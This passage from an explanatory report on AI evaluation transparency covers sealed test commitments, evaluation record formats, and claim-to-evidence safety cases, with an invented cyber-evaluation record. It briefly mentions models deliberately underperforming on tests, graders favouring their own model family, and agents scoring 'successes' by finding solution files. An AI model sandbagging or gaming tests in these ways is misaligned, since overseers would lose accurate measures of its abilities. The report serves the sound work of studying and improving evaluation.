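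A registry could close this loophole by verifying each developer's identity, numbering its commitments in order, and requiring the developer to reveal all of them by a deadline. Readers would treat any that stayed sealed as failures. A developer that had committed to five limits would then have to publish all five. IETF's *CPP Core* (2026), a draft about proving when and with what device someone captured a photo or video, includes a similar check that detects deleted entries in a collection.

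These rules work only if readers ignore commitments made outside the registry. Otherwise the developer could put one declaration in the registry and timestamp the other four with a different authority.

Publishing the declaration openly before the test is simpler, because everyone can then see how many declarations there are. Falsify's public registry does this by default. If the model is unannounced, or the developer doesn't want to describe the tasks yet, the developer might want to keep the plan secret until the results are ready. For such cases, Falsify has a sealed mode that publishes only the hash and the timestamps.

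### Guessing a secret pass mark

Sealing a declaration doesn't necessarily keep it secret. Suppose outsiders know or can guess everything in the developer's declaration except the pass mark, which is a whole-number percentage. They can write out all 101 possible declarations, from 0% to 100%, hash each one and see which hash matches the developer's. An ordinary laptop can do this in well under a second. Even a pass mark given to two decimal places would leave only 10,001 possibilities.

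The solution is a salt, a long random string that the developer adds before hashing:

commitment = SHA-256(salt + declaration)

The developer keeps the salt secret and publishes it later with the declaration. A salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all against a single declaration would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses per second. The developer needs a new salt for every commitment. If a salt is lost, nobody can check the commitment made with it.

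The salt should also have a fixed length. Otherwise one commitment might match two different declarations. For example, a salt of "71" followed by a pass mark of "50" and a salt of "715" followed by a pass mark of "0" both give the string "7150". Öztürk is seeking a security review that would test, among other things, whether anyone can open a sealed PRML commitment as a different set of criteria.

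Salts make it harder to detect that a developer has committed to several pass marks. Without salts, a suspicious outsider could use the same guessing method to find all five of the developer's secret pass marks in a public log, but salted hashes look unrelated. A registry that counts commitments is therefore even more important when they are sealed than when they are open.

Both sealed and open commitments must also remain checkable for years. The EU Code requires developers to keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years, and by then a timestamp authority may have closed or changed its keys. Öztürk wants receipts from 2026 to be checkable offline in 2036 and has asked for $3,000 to work on this. PRML's first version accepts only SHA-256, so it would need a new version if researchers found a serious weakness in that function. Developers could protect older commitments by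 timestamping them again with a newer function before the old one fails.

### Lodging the plan with a trusted party

A developer could avoid most of this by sending its full plan to a regulator or auditor before the test. The recipient records the date and later compares the plan with the results, so the developer doesn't need a salt or canonical form. Unlike a timestamp authority, the recipient can also read the plan, so it would notice five different pass marks or ask why the limit is so high.

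Whether this is enough depends on who needs to be convinced. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) treats such plans as part of a relationship between an analyst and a decision-maker. In the model in an earlier version, *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022), the decision-maker first commits to a decision rule. The analyst then chooses a plan, sees the data and reports selected statistics. If a regulator is deciding whether an AI model needs stronger safeguards, a plan in the regulator's files may be all the proof it needs. The regulator could also set the pass mark itself, which would leave the developer no choice over it.

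When a developer sends its test plan to an auditor or regulator, other readers have to trust that recipient. An auditor that depends on the developer for income might accept a late change, and a regulator might lose the file or be unwilling to confirm what it contains. The recipient also can't tell from the plan alone whether the developer had already run the test. An auditor that supervises the run can find out more, but it still won't see every test the developer runs privately.

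Lodging a plan resembles the managed assessments that one assurance firm described to Öztürk, in which the criteria are fixed before testing. Öztürk calls this similarity the best objection so far, because it suggests that fewer people need a separate verification layer than the project assumes. Falsify's own paid service is similar, since both sides sign a plan before testing.

The objection is weaker for anyone other than the assessor and its client. The AI Verify Foundation, which helps run Singapore's assurance sandbox, says that neither it nor any regulator receives participants' test results unless the company or its tester asks to share them and the recipient agrees. A buyer who reads one of the published case studies therefore can't assume that a public body has seen the results, let alone the original criteria.

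The two approaches work well together. In the invented example, the developer could file its full declaration with an auditor and publish the salted hash on the same day. The auditor would confirm that there was only one plan. Once the developer published the declaration and salt with its results, readers could check for themselves that the 50% limit was in the plan from the start.

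## Writing the record of a single evaluation

An evaluation record describes the test a developer actually ran, rather than the planned test described in a declaration. The record should stop readers from misreading the score, so a good way to judge any field in it is to ask what someone might wrongly conclude if that field were missing.

Three projects cover most of what a record needs. Every Eval Ever is a shared data format with a public database of results. STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluation Cards combines results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards come from the EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people, according to the coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*.

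### The five blocks of Every Eval Ever

In May 2026 the Every Eval Ever database held more than 200,000 results for about 22,000 models. Each record describes one run of one model in JSON, a text format that software can read. Batzner and colleagues divide each record into five blocks: source, model and access, configuration, results, and task-level data.

The source block records who ran the test, and whether the contributor ran it or copied the result from a paper or leaderboard. Without it, a reader could mistake a developer's own score for independent confirmation, especially when an outside website republishes the score. EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* (July 2026) lists an unfinished fix that would make the records for results from one such site, LLM Stats, show who ran each test rather than who collected the scores. One reviewer also asked why the format considers only the tester's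 relationship to the model's developer. An organisation that tests other companies' models on its own benchmark counts as a third party, even though it may want the benchmark to look good.

The model block gives the exact model and how the tester accessed it, either through a company's online service or by running it on their own computers with particular software. The same model can produce different answers through different services. A reader who doesn't know this may think a gap between two scores comes from the models when it comes from the services.

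The configuration block covers settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, and the maximum length of an answer. If the length limit is too low, the model may run out of space before it reaches the answer, and a reader may conclude that it couldn't solve the problem. When the contributor doesn't know a setting, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in the software's default, because readers would take the default for the value actually used.

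The results block contains the information needed to interpret the score. A score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on many programming tests. A less obvious problem is that perplexity depends on the unit used to average the loss. Batzner and colleagues give two values for Llama-2-7B on the same text, 5.47 and 8.79, both calculated from the same total loss. One program divided the loss by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words. If both values were recorded only as "perplexity", the model would appear to have got much worse.

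A field for whether lower scores are better is hard to fill in for dangerous-capability tests, because the answer depends on the reader. A developer hoping to show that its model is harmless wants a low score, while a security company choosing a tool to find flaws in its own software wants a high one. The evaluator should record that a higher score means more capability and let readers decide whether that is good.

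The results block also doesn't distinguish averages over several tests from results of a single test, so a reader could mistake an average over all languages for the score in one of them. Several of the 79 open comments in the July review were requests for a way to tell the two apart.

The fifth block is an optional file with every prompt, answer and score. Batzner and colleagues showed its value by rerunning three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM and comparing their results with HELM's published results question by question. Most of the scores matched, but two of the mismatches would have been hard to explain from the totals alone.

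- On a test of matching product descriptions, both runs had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but not one question was the same. A newer version of a data-processing library had put the source data in a different order, so the same random seed picked different products.
- On a reasoning test, the model Pythia-6.9B had scored zero in the official run with a set of blank answers. The model had in fact written answers, but each began with a line break, which the harness treated as the signal to stop.

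The second case matters for safety testing because a developer could easily present a zero like that as proof that its model lacks an ability. The blank answers showed that something was wrong, but the researchers had to look in HELM's files to find the cause.

### Partial and conflicting records

Contributors can leave most of an Every Eval Ever record blank. Version 0.2.2 of the format requires seven main fields: the format version, a run ID, the record's creation time, the source, the harness, the model and the results. Each result must include the test's name, the source of its data, the meaning of the metric and the score. The configuration and task-level data are optional. IBM Research says the project allows blanks to avoid losing valuable data.

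Contributors left many fields blank. The table shows how often they filled in some of the fields, averaged over the 31 reporting formats in the database.

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the test data | 96% |
| Identifier for the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service used to run the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
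| Maximum answer length | 23% |

These averages give each format equal weight, however many results it supplied. Counting individual results instead, only about 2% name the service.

When two records conflict, the database keeps both. For example, LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, are in separate records, each of which lists the harness used. The software that checks submissions warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them. Project staff don't decide which of two valid results is correct, and nobody can overwrite a record once the database has accepted it.

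This preserves evidence but leaves more work for the people who use it. An analyst who averaged the two LLaMA records would get 56.25, a score that none of the harnesses produced.

### What STREAM adds for dangerous capabilities

Every Eval Ever has no dedicated block for safeguards or for how hard the tester tried to elicit an ability. Contributors can record these only in free-form fields for extra details. This may be partly because the designers included a field only if somebody already reported it and they expected that others could report it too.

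STREAM is based on what an outside expert would need to know. McCaslin and colleagues revised it with feedback from 23 specialists in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, but they expect that it will be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity.

The list has 28 criteria in six groups, the last of which covers the conclusions that developers draw from their results. Each criterion has a minimum level and a level for full credit, so outsiders can also use the list to grade reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) does. The information has to be in the model report itself. If human experts' score appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark, the developer gets no credit for it.

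For the first group, on threat relevance, the developer must state what ability the test measures, who might misuse it and how. Readers need to know whether the test measures general biology knowledge or the ability to help someone make a weapon, because a model could have the first without the second. The developer must also give at least one sample question and, for full credit, say whether it is typical of the test. Otherwise readers may judge the whole test by an unusually hard question.

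The scoring criteria cover the number of questions, the form of the answers and the grading. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI made a published benchmark called ProtocolQA harder by changing its multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. A reader who didn't know this and compared o3's score with older ones would underestimate the model. If people graded the answers, the report should state their qualifications and how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, the report should state whether anyone checked its grades against those of human experts or another automatic grader. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automatic graders gave higher marks to models from their own family.

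For elicitation, the developer must name the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active, and describe the prompts, tools and any extra training. To earn full credit, it must also state the limits on time or tokens. A phrase such as "custom fine-tuning" gives readers much less information than a description of the data and method. These details matter even when the safeguards are off, because removing safeguards can damage a model's abilities. In two tests in one OpenAI report, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them, so a developer can't assume the result without safeguards is the most its model can do.

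STREAM also asks for a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions, such as different tools. In most cases, it recommends reporting the highest score as well as the average, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. In an invented example from the standard, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run.

The human baseline is a score from people who took the same test. The report should state how many took part, what expertise they had, how the developer recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison.

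### How Evaluation Cards joins the data

A record of a run doesn't usually explain what the benchmark measures or describe its known weaknesses. Evaluation Cards gets this information from a second project, Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to write a description of each benchmark from papers and online catalogues, then checks the description for factual consistency. A third set of sources provides facts about each model, such as its release date.

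Reuel and colleagues had to match model names before they could join these sources. Different sources can call the same model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and software would treat these as three models. Matching them is risky because "gpt-4-0613" refers to one dated version, while "gpt-4" may not, so a merged entry could combine results from versions that behave differently.

Evaluation Cards then places each score on a path with up to five levels. Reuel and colleagues use the example of GPT-5 scoring 0.994 on "MATH".

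| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks (not always present) | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path keeps readers from mistaking 99.4% on one part of MATH-500 for the score on every benchmark in the family. Deciding what belongs at which level can be hard. The research paper lists MMLU-Pro as a benchmark, but the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* gives it as an example of a composite.

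The site also flags scores that may not be comparable. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* gives the rule for a group of scores on the same test:

(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the scale) > 0.05

For LLaMA 65B on MMLU, this is (63.7 − 48.8)/100, or 0.149, well above the limit. The rule ignores random variation. If repeat runs have a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point scale, two correctly reported runs will differ by more than 5 points about 8% of the time. A flag is therefore a reason to check the settings, but it doesn't prove there was an error.

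Readers who want less detail can use a summary view, which shows the median when a model has several results for a benchmark. The median of two results is their midpoint, so this view could show the meaningless 56.25 for LLaMA. The researcher view lists each source's score and settings separately.

The three projects compare as follows.

| | Every Eval Ever | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
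| Purpose | To store results from any source in one format | To let outsiders judge how a developer tested for dangerous capabilities | To put published results in context and show what is missing |
| Required fields | Seven main fields, plus four for each result | 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of grading or baseline | None; the site counts how many of 28 documentation fields each benchmark has |
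| Machine-readability | High: JSON with automatic checks | Low: written text, with a template | High: software builds the cards from databases |
| What it leaves out | Threat scenarios, safeguards and elicitation effort, except as extra details | Common field names and formats; risks other than chemical and biological ones | Unpublished tests, and most facts missing from its sources |

A developer could fill in an Every Eval Ever record for each run and add the STREAM information as extra fields. Evaluation Cards could then display the standard part without further work from the developer.

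Reuel and colleagues compare several other proposals with their own. BenchmarkCards describes a benchmark independently of any model. Audit Cards covers the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the testers' resources and whether anyone reviewed their work. Eval Factsheets is a structured form for documenting how an evaluation works. None of the three stores the results of individual runs.

### Extra fields for agent tests

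An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that a single correct output proves nothing about such a system. The result also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Batzner and colleagues' data includes an example from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

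| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Opus 4.5 is far better than the older Opus 4.1 when both run with Claude Code, but it looks worse when both run with CORE-Agent. A record that named only the model and the benchmark could support either conclusion, so the record of an agent evaluation also needs the scaffold, its version and the tools it provided.

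The record also needs to state the limits on time, tokens and money, and how much of each the agent used. An agent that fails most tasks because it runs out of time may do much better with more time, while one that gives up early probably won't. Systems with the same score can also differ in cost. On CocoaBench, the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw both reached 45.1% with GPT-5.4, but Codex cost about $0.70 per task and OpenClaw about $1.00.

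The number of attempts can change the meaning of a score completely. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In the invented example, the model solves 44% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, it would solve about 6% of them on a single attempt. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its single-attempt rate would also be 44%. The actual single-attempt rate could be anywhere between 6% and 44%, and a reader can't work it out from the headline score. A model with a 6% rate would usually need several tries to solve a task, which matters if an attacker gets caught after one failure.

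The most useful addition is the full action log, which contains the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. It can show that a "success" came from finding a solution file, or that a "failure" came from a broken tool. Every Eval Ever has a place for such logs, but testers often don't publish them. *ReproEvalCard* (2026) examined 55 papers on systems that run language models in several stages and found that 61% had no record of the intermediate steps and 75% had no description of how the researchers controlled randomness.

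*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes stricter rules about what a log can prove. A malicious message in the log shows that someone attacked the agent, not that the agent obeyed. The result of a tool call counts as evidence of the agent's behaviour only if the record also includes the agent's request for that call. Another model's opinion that the agent misbehaved never counts as proof by itself. These distinctions are sensible, but Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which publishes the format. The paper describes the format as a first step towards a common standard.

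### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues used their system to measure how well people document evaluations. They collected about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark path and a metric, and checked whether each included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Ordinary tests needed only the temperature and the maximum answer length, while agent tests also needed the harness, the plan and the limits.

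At least one of these fields was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. Every agent test lacked both the plan and the limits. Developers disclosed less than independent testers. In 180 cases where both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent testers' records contained 16.6% of them on average. This comparison is fairly convincing because it holds the model and benchmark constant, but the 180 cases are a small and probably unrepresentative part of the collection.

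The 96.5% figure could be too high or too low. Some tests lacked a temperature setting that they didn't need, because temperature has no effect when a harness only compares the probabilities of fixed answers, as two of the three harnesses did in the LLaMA case. A setting may also appear in the original paper but not in the leaderboard or file from which the project took the score. But the check didn't require the random seed or the hardware, so even the 3.5% that passed might be hard to reproduce.

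The project has since replaced this check with a list of eight items, including the harness version and which part of the test set the tester used. Testers need to supply only the items that apply to their kind of test. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of results in a larger collection leave out at least one item. This doesn't show that reporting has improved, because both the check and the collection changed.

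The audit's second measure was how completely each benchmark was documented. The score is the average over 28 fields, where *s* is 1 for a complete field, 0 for an empty one and a fraction for a partly complete one:

completeness = (1/28) × Σ *s*(field)

The median was 10.7%, equivalent to three full fields out of 28. But many of the fields come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore had no such description, even if its makers had documented it well elsewhere, so the low figure partly reflects the project's progress with its own data.

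Missing records could also inflate the share of model-benchmark pairs with only one reporter (98.2% of 49,865), because the database leaves out any independent test that nobody added. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Independent checks were therefore less common for agent tests than for safety tests, even though the choice of scaffold can reverse a comparison between agents.

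The collection over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest, most advanced models. The Every Eval Ever database, its source of results, also heavily over-represents American companies, and five companies made 23 of the 24 systems with the most results. The audit is good evidence that poor documentation is common for well-known models on public benchmarks, but it provides much less evidence about tests in other languages, smaller models or developers' private safety tests.

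### Strict and permissive formats

Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards accept incomplete records and show the gaps. Bousetouane's format is much stricter. Its software recalculates whether each piece of evidence meets the rules, rejects any record that doesn't match its calculation, and never counts an unknown outcome as a pass.

For results that already exist, the permissive approach is clearly better. If Every Eval Ever had required the name of the service that ran each model, it would have had to reject about 98% of its results. Testers can't always recover old settings, and repeating the tests is expensive. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the database would cost up to $370,000, excluding agent tests and repeat runs.

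This argument doesn't apply to a developer that is about to test its own model, because the developer chooses the settings and its harness can save them. If the developer may leave any field blank, it can omit the inconvenient ones and still say that it uses the standard format. Readers also can't tell whether a blank means that the value is unknown, secret or not applicable.

Making a field compulsory doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Every Eval Ever requires the name of the harness, but according to the July review, contributors who hadn't used a standard harness entered many different things, and "unknown" is the suggested entry for anyone who doesn't know the name. A record can therefore pass the automatic checks without identifying the harness.

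A disclosure standard could use one format with two levels of strictness. Archived results would need only the basic fields. Any new result that a developer cites to support a safety claim would also need the configuration, safeguards, elicitation, uncertainty and, for agents, the limits and log. The developer would have to mark each blank field "not applicable", "withheld" or "unknown". If it ran the test itself, it would also have to explain each "unknown".

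The extra work should be modest, since software can fill in many of the fields. Every Eval Ever already converts files from HELM, the EleutherAI harness and Inspect automatically. Others can extend the format through its fields for extra details, and a project for the web publishing system Drupal plans to store its own data there. People would still have to write the parts that a harness can't supply, such as the threat scenario and the reason for omitting a human baseline.

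### A completed record

The developer in the invented example could record its run with safeguards off and full elicitation as follows. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Source** | |
| Tester | The developer (first-party) |
| Dates | 18–21 January 2027 |
| Declaration | Filed 11 January 2027; hash included in the run's log |
| **Model and access** | |
| Model | The exact checkpoint planned for release, run on the developer's own computers |
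| Safeguards | Off |
| **Test and threat** | |
| Threat scenario | A person with basic programming skills uses the model to break into computer systems |
| Tasks | All 200 tasks in version 1.0, written by the developer's security staff |
| Scoring | The harness checks automatically whether each exploit works |
| **Configuration** | |
| Harness and scaffold | Internal harness, version 3.2; internal scaffold, version 1.4 |
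| Settings | Temperature 1.0; random seed 42 |
| Tools | Command line, code editor and debugger; no internet access |
| Attempts and limits | Ten attempts per task; two hours and 2 million tokens per attempt |
| Elicitation | 120 hours of staff time on 40 separate practice tasks |
| **Results** | |
| Score | 88 of 200 tasks solved at least once (44%); higher means more capable |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 37.1% to 50.9%, using the declared formula; one complete run |
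| Single-attempt success | 19% on average |
| Attempts that reached a limit | 310 of 2,000 |
| Refusals | 14 attempts, all completed after a retry |
| Comparison | No human baseline, because the developer could not recruit enough experts in time; its previous model solved 54 tasks under the same conditions |
| **Logs and changes** | |
| Action log | Complete; withheld from the public because it contains working exploits |
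| Other runs | An earlier run stopped after 30 tasks when the harness failed; partial results kept |
| Deviations from the declaration | None |

Several of these entries would change how a careful reader interprets the 44%. The model reached a time or token limit in about one attempt in six, so it might solve more tasks with a larger budget. It also succeeded in only 19% of single attempts, so an attacker would often need more than one try. The developer's staff wrote the tasks, so outsiders have reason to ask whether the tasks are harder than the attacks in the threat scenario.

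## Linking each published claim to its evidence

A developer's record might show that a model solved 88 of 200 hacking tasks. The developer usually publishes a conclusion, such as "the model does not pose a serious cyber risk". To reach that conclusion, the developer has to assume that the tasks resemble real attacks, that its staff drew out the model's full ability, and that a dangerous model would have scored higher. A claim-to-evidence map lists these assumptions so that a reader who doubts the conclusion can find the one that looks wrong.

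### Building the map

Suppose the developer in the invented example drafts this sentence for its model report: "Extensive testing shows that our model does not pose a serious cyber risk, even without safeguards." It would build the map in five steps:

1. Split the text into claims that could each be true or false on their own.
2. Give each claim a scope: the model version, the users and the conditions.
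3. List the evaluation records that support the claim and those that count against it.
4. State the assumption that carries each result to the claim.
5. State what result would defeat the claim.

The draft sentence makes at least three claims: the testing was extensive, the model poses no serious cyber risk, and this remains true with the safeguards off. They need different evidence. A log of staff hours could support the first claim, but not the other two.

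Scope matters because a claim can hold for one group of users and fail for another. A model that gives little help to someone using a chat window may give much more to someone who connects it to hacking tools. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists scope as one of four components of a safety case, along with the objective, the argument and the evidence, and requires the developer to state the conditions under which the argument is valid.

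Some research papers already list their evidence claim by claim. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) comes with a ledger that links every sentence and table cell containing a number to a line in a frozen file. Software has checked that the numbers match, but people have not yet finished signing off on the entries. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) has a ledger that also includes claims the evidence does not support. Listing them is useful because a claim that the evidence has already refuted can otherwise easily reappear in a press release.

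Checking a ledger of this kind will catch a wrong number but not a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct one, so the map also needs to list the assumptions behind each claim and the conditions under which the claim would fail.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers have long written arguments of this kind, which they call safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) contains a draft safety case for the claim that a model isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable cyber risk, which is very close to the invented developer's claim.

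The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, evidence is something like a test result or an expert review, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Most of its arguments are of two types, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can test directly with a testable claim about something similar. Each argument has an assumption attached, called a side-claim.

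One branch of the template runs roughly as follows.

| Claim | Assumption needed to support it with the claim below |
|---|---|
| The model creates no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks | The developer has identified the attack scenarios that matter |
| The model can't help a non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could | The chosen tasks and pass marks are good stand-ins for this ability |
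| The model stays below the pass marks on two sets of hacking challenges | The test set-ups cover the ways an attacker would use the model |
| The model stayed below them in a particular test | Staff made no serious errors and elicited the model's full ability |

The assumptions are also claims, and most need evidence. For example, Goemans and colleagues suggest justifying a pass mark by giving the same challenges to people at each skill level. They leave a few assumptions unsupported, including that weak effort by the testers and deliberate underperformance by the model are the only important reasons a test might underestimate the model's abilities.

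The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. A government's hackers might train the model on a private collection of software flaws and get better results than the developer could. The authors suggest outside review of the tasks to address the first problem and cautious pass marks to allow for the second.

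Even this careful template has a gap between one of its claims and the evidence. It supports the claim about entirely new types of cyberattack with a monitoring system, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives no argument connecting this evidence to the claim. An argument is needed because an emergency plan reduces risk only if the developer can act before the damage is done. Goemans and colleagues list the possibility of acting too late as a defeater, but leave it to be resolved in a full safety case.

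### How far a score can stretch

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for about a century, since an intelligence test is useful only if its score reflects more than performance on the test itself. They use the term validity for the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) applies this concept to AI. It begins by distinguishing claims about a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which is abstract. For example, "solves 44% of these tasks" concerns a criterion, while "cyberattack capability" is a construct.

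They then distinguish five forms of validity. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the 200 invented tasks.

| Form of validity | General question | Question for the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Do the tasks include tricking employees and moving through a network, or only flaws in single programs? |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with an accepted standard, or predict one? | Do models with higher scores also do better in a realistic simulated network? |
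| Construct | Does the test measure the abstract ability and nothing else? | Does a low score mean poor hacking skills, or trouble with the command line? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Would the model do as well with other tools or against systems that people are defending? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? | Would a pass lead the developer to leave out safeguards that it needs? |

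The further a claim goes beyond the test, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues show this with GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is fairly good evidence that a model can answer questions of this type, if the benchmark covers the subjects well and the result carries over to similar tests. To claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general, a developer would also need to show that GPQA scores predict results on something like real graduate exams, and the GPQA paper has no such evidence. A claim about general reasoning is even harder to support, because the model may simply have memorised a lot of science.

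An imperfect test is still useful under the framework, because a developer whose evidence is too weak for a broad claim can make a narrower one. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a short version for policymakers, reduces the method to asking what the company claimed, what it tested and whether the two match.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the same idea into logical notation:

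*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

Here *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* is the set of assumptions, and *I* is the inference someone wants to draw. *M*(*F*) and *A* together imply *I*, but *M*(*F*) alone usually doesn't. The proposed procedure is to define the inference, specify the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and restrict the inference to what the evidence supports.

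The main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify the object in a photograph. Researchers who rebuilt the test with new photographs found that models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. An ImageNet score is therefore poor evidence of how often a model will be wrong on other photographs, but much better evidence of which of two models is more accurate. A developer could honestly publish the comparison and drop the claim about the absolute error rate.

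### Results that rule a capability in or out

A map should also show how strong each result is. The STREAM reporting standard asks developers to state which scores would "rule in" a dangerous capability, giving high confidence that the model has it, and which would "rule out" the capability. Many tests can do only one. If a model fails an easy test, it probably lacks the harder skill, but passing doesn't show that it has that skill.

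McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the questions are much easier than helping someone with real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% would therefore almost certainly lack expert-level ability. A model that scores above 60% might have it, but the developer would need to run further tests. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers wouldn't use.

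For full credit, a developer must say whether it chose these ranges before or after running the test. It must also explain how much each test contributed to its overall conclusion. In another invented example, the developer treats a study of novices working with the model as its primary evidence and a multiple-choice benchmark as supporting evidence, because the study resembled the real threat much more closely.

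STREAM also asks developers to state what evidence would have falsified their conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a developer that will move its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. A reader can check the results against such a rule, but not against a statement that the developer "considered all the evidence".

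Real reports have not met this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three unusually detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None stated concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions.

The same comparison showed that a missing baseline can hide evidence against a reassuring claim. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests. When the researchers added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But on at least one test, the experts had answered a harder version, which would have made the model look better by comparison.

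### Holding the evidence before making the claim

Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. Evidence collected afterwards is no substitute. If an advertisement promises a particular level of proof, with words such as "tests prove", the company must have at least that level. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on factors such as what experts would consider enough and how much harm a false claim could do.

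A developer could follow this rule by recording, in each row of its map, the dates when it completed the evidence and when it first made the claim. If it announced on launch day that its model was safe but finished the relevant test a week later, the dates would show that the claim came before the evidence, even if the model passed.

The advertising rule requires a company to hold evidence but not to publish it, so in that respect it is weaker than a disclosure standard. It also may not cover every statement in a technical report, though a developer that repeats a safety claim on a product page is much more clearly advertising. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn that others may compare the records required by state AI laws with what companies tell investors, customers and the public. A company that has mapped its claims to their evidence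 can make that comparison first.

### Two audits of published claims

Two papers presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to measure how many published claims readers can check.

| | Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check* | Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance* |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators | 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM |
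| Rubric | Six fields on whether an outsider could reproduce the claim | Three-point scale based on OECD policy |
| Main result | 21% directly verifiable | 38.1% well supported; 20.1% unsubstantiated |
| Safety claims | Not reported separately | 26.3% well supported; 28.1% unsubstantiated |

Chaudhury asked whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and a lack of access to what the reader would need, such as the test environment. A map could fix the ambiguous wording without new testing. Better records would fix the incomplete descriptions, but the access problem would remain wherever a developer has good reasons to keep its tasks private.

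Mahule's sample is larger and covers claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. About 42% of all the claims fell between "well supported" and "unsubstantiated", so the claims outside the 38.1% that were well supported are not all baseless. Safety claims had the weakest support, which is worrying because they are the claims outsiders most need to check.

Neither percentage is a good estimate for AI developers in general. Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept, and 21% of 61 is only about 13 claims. Even if the claims were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 11% to 31%. Mahule's interval is narrower, at 33.5% to 42.8%, but it reflects only sampling error, not the possibility that another auditor would have graded the claims differently.

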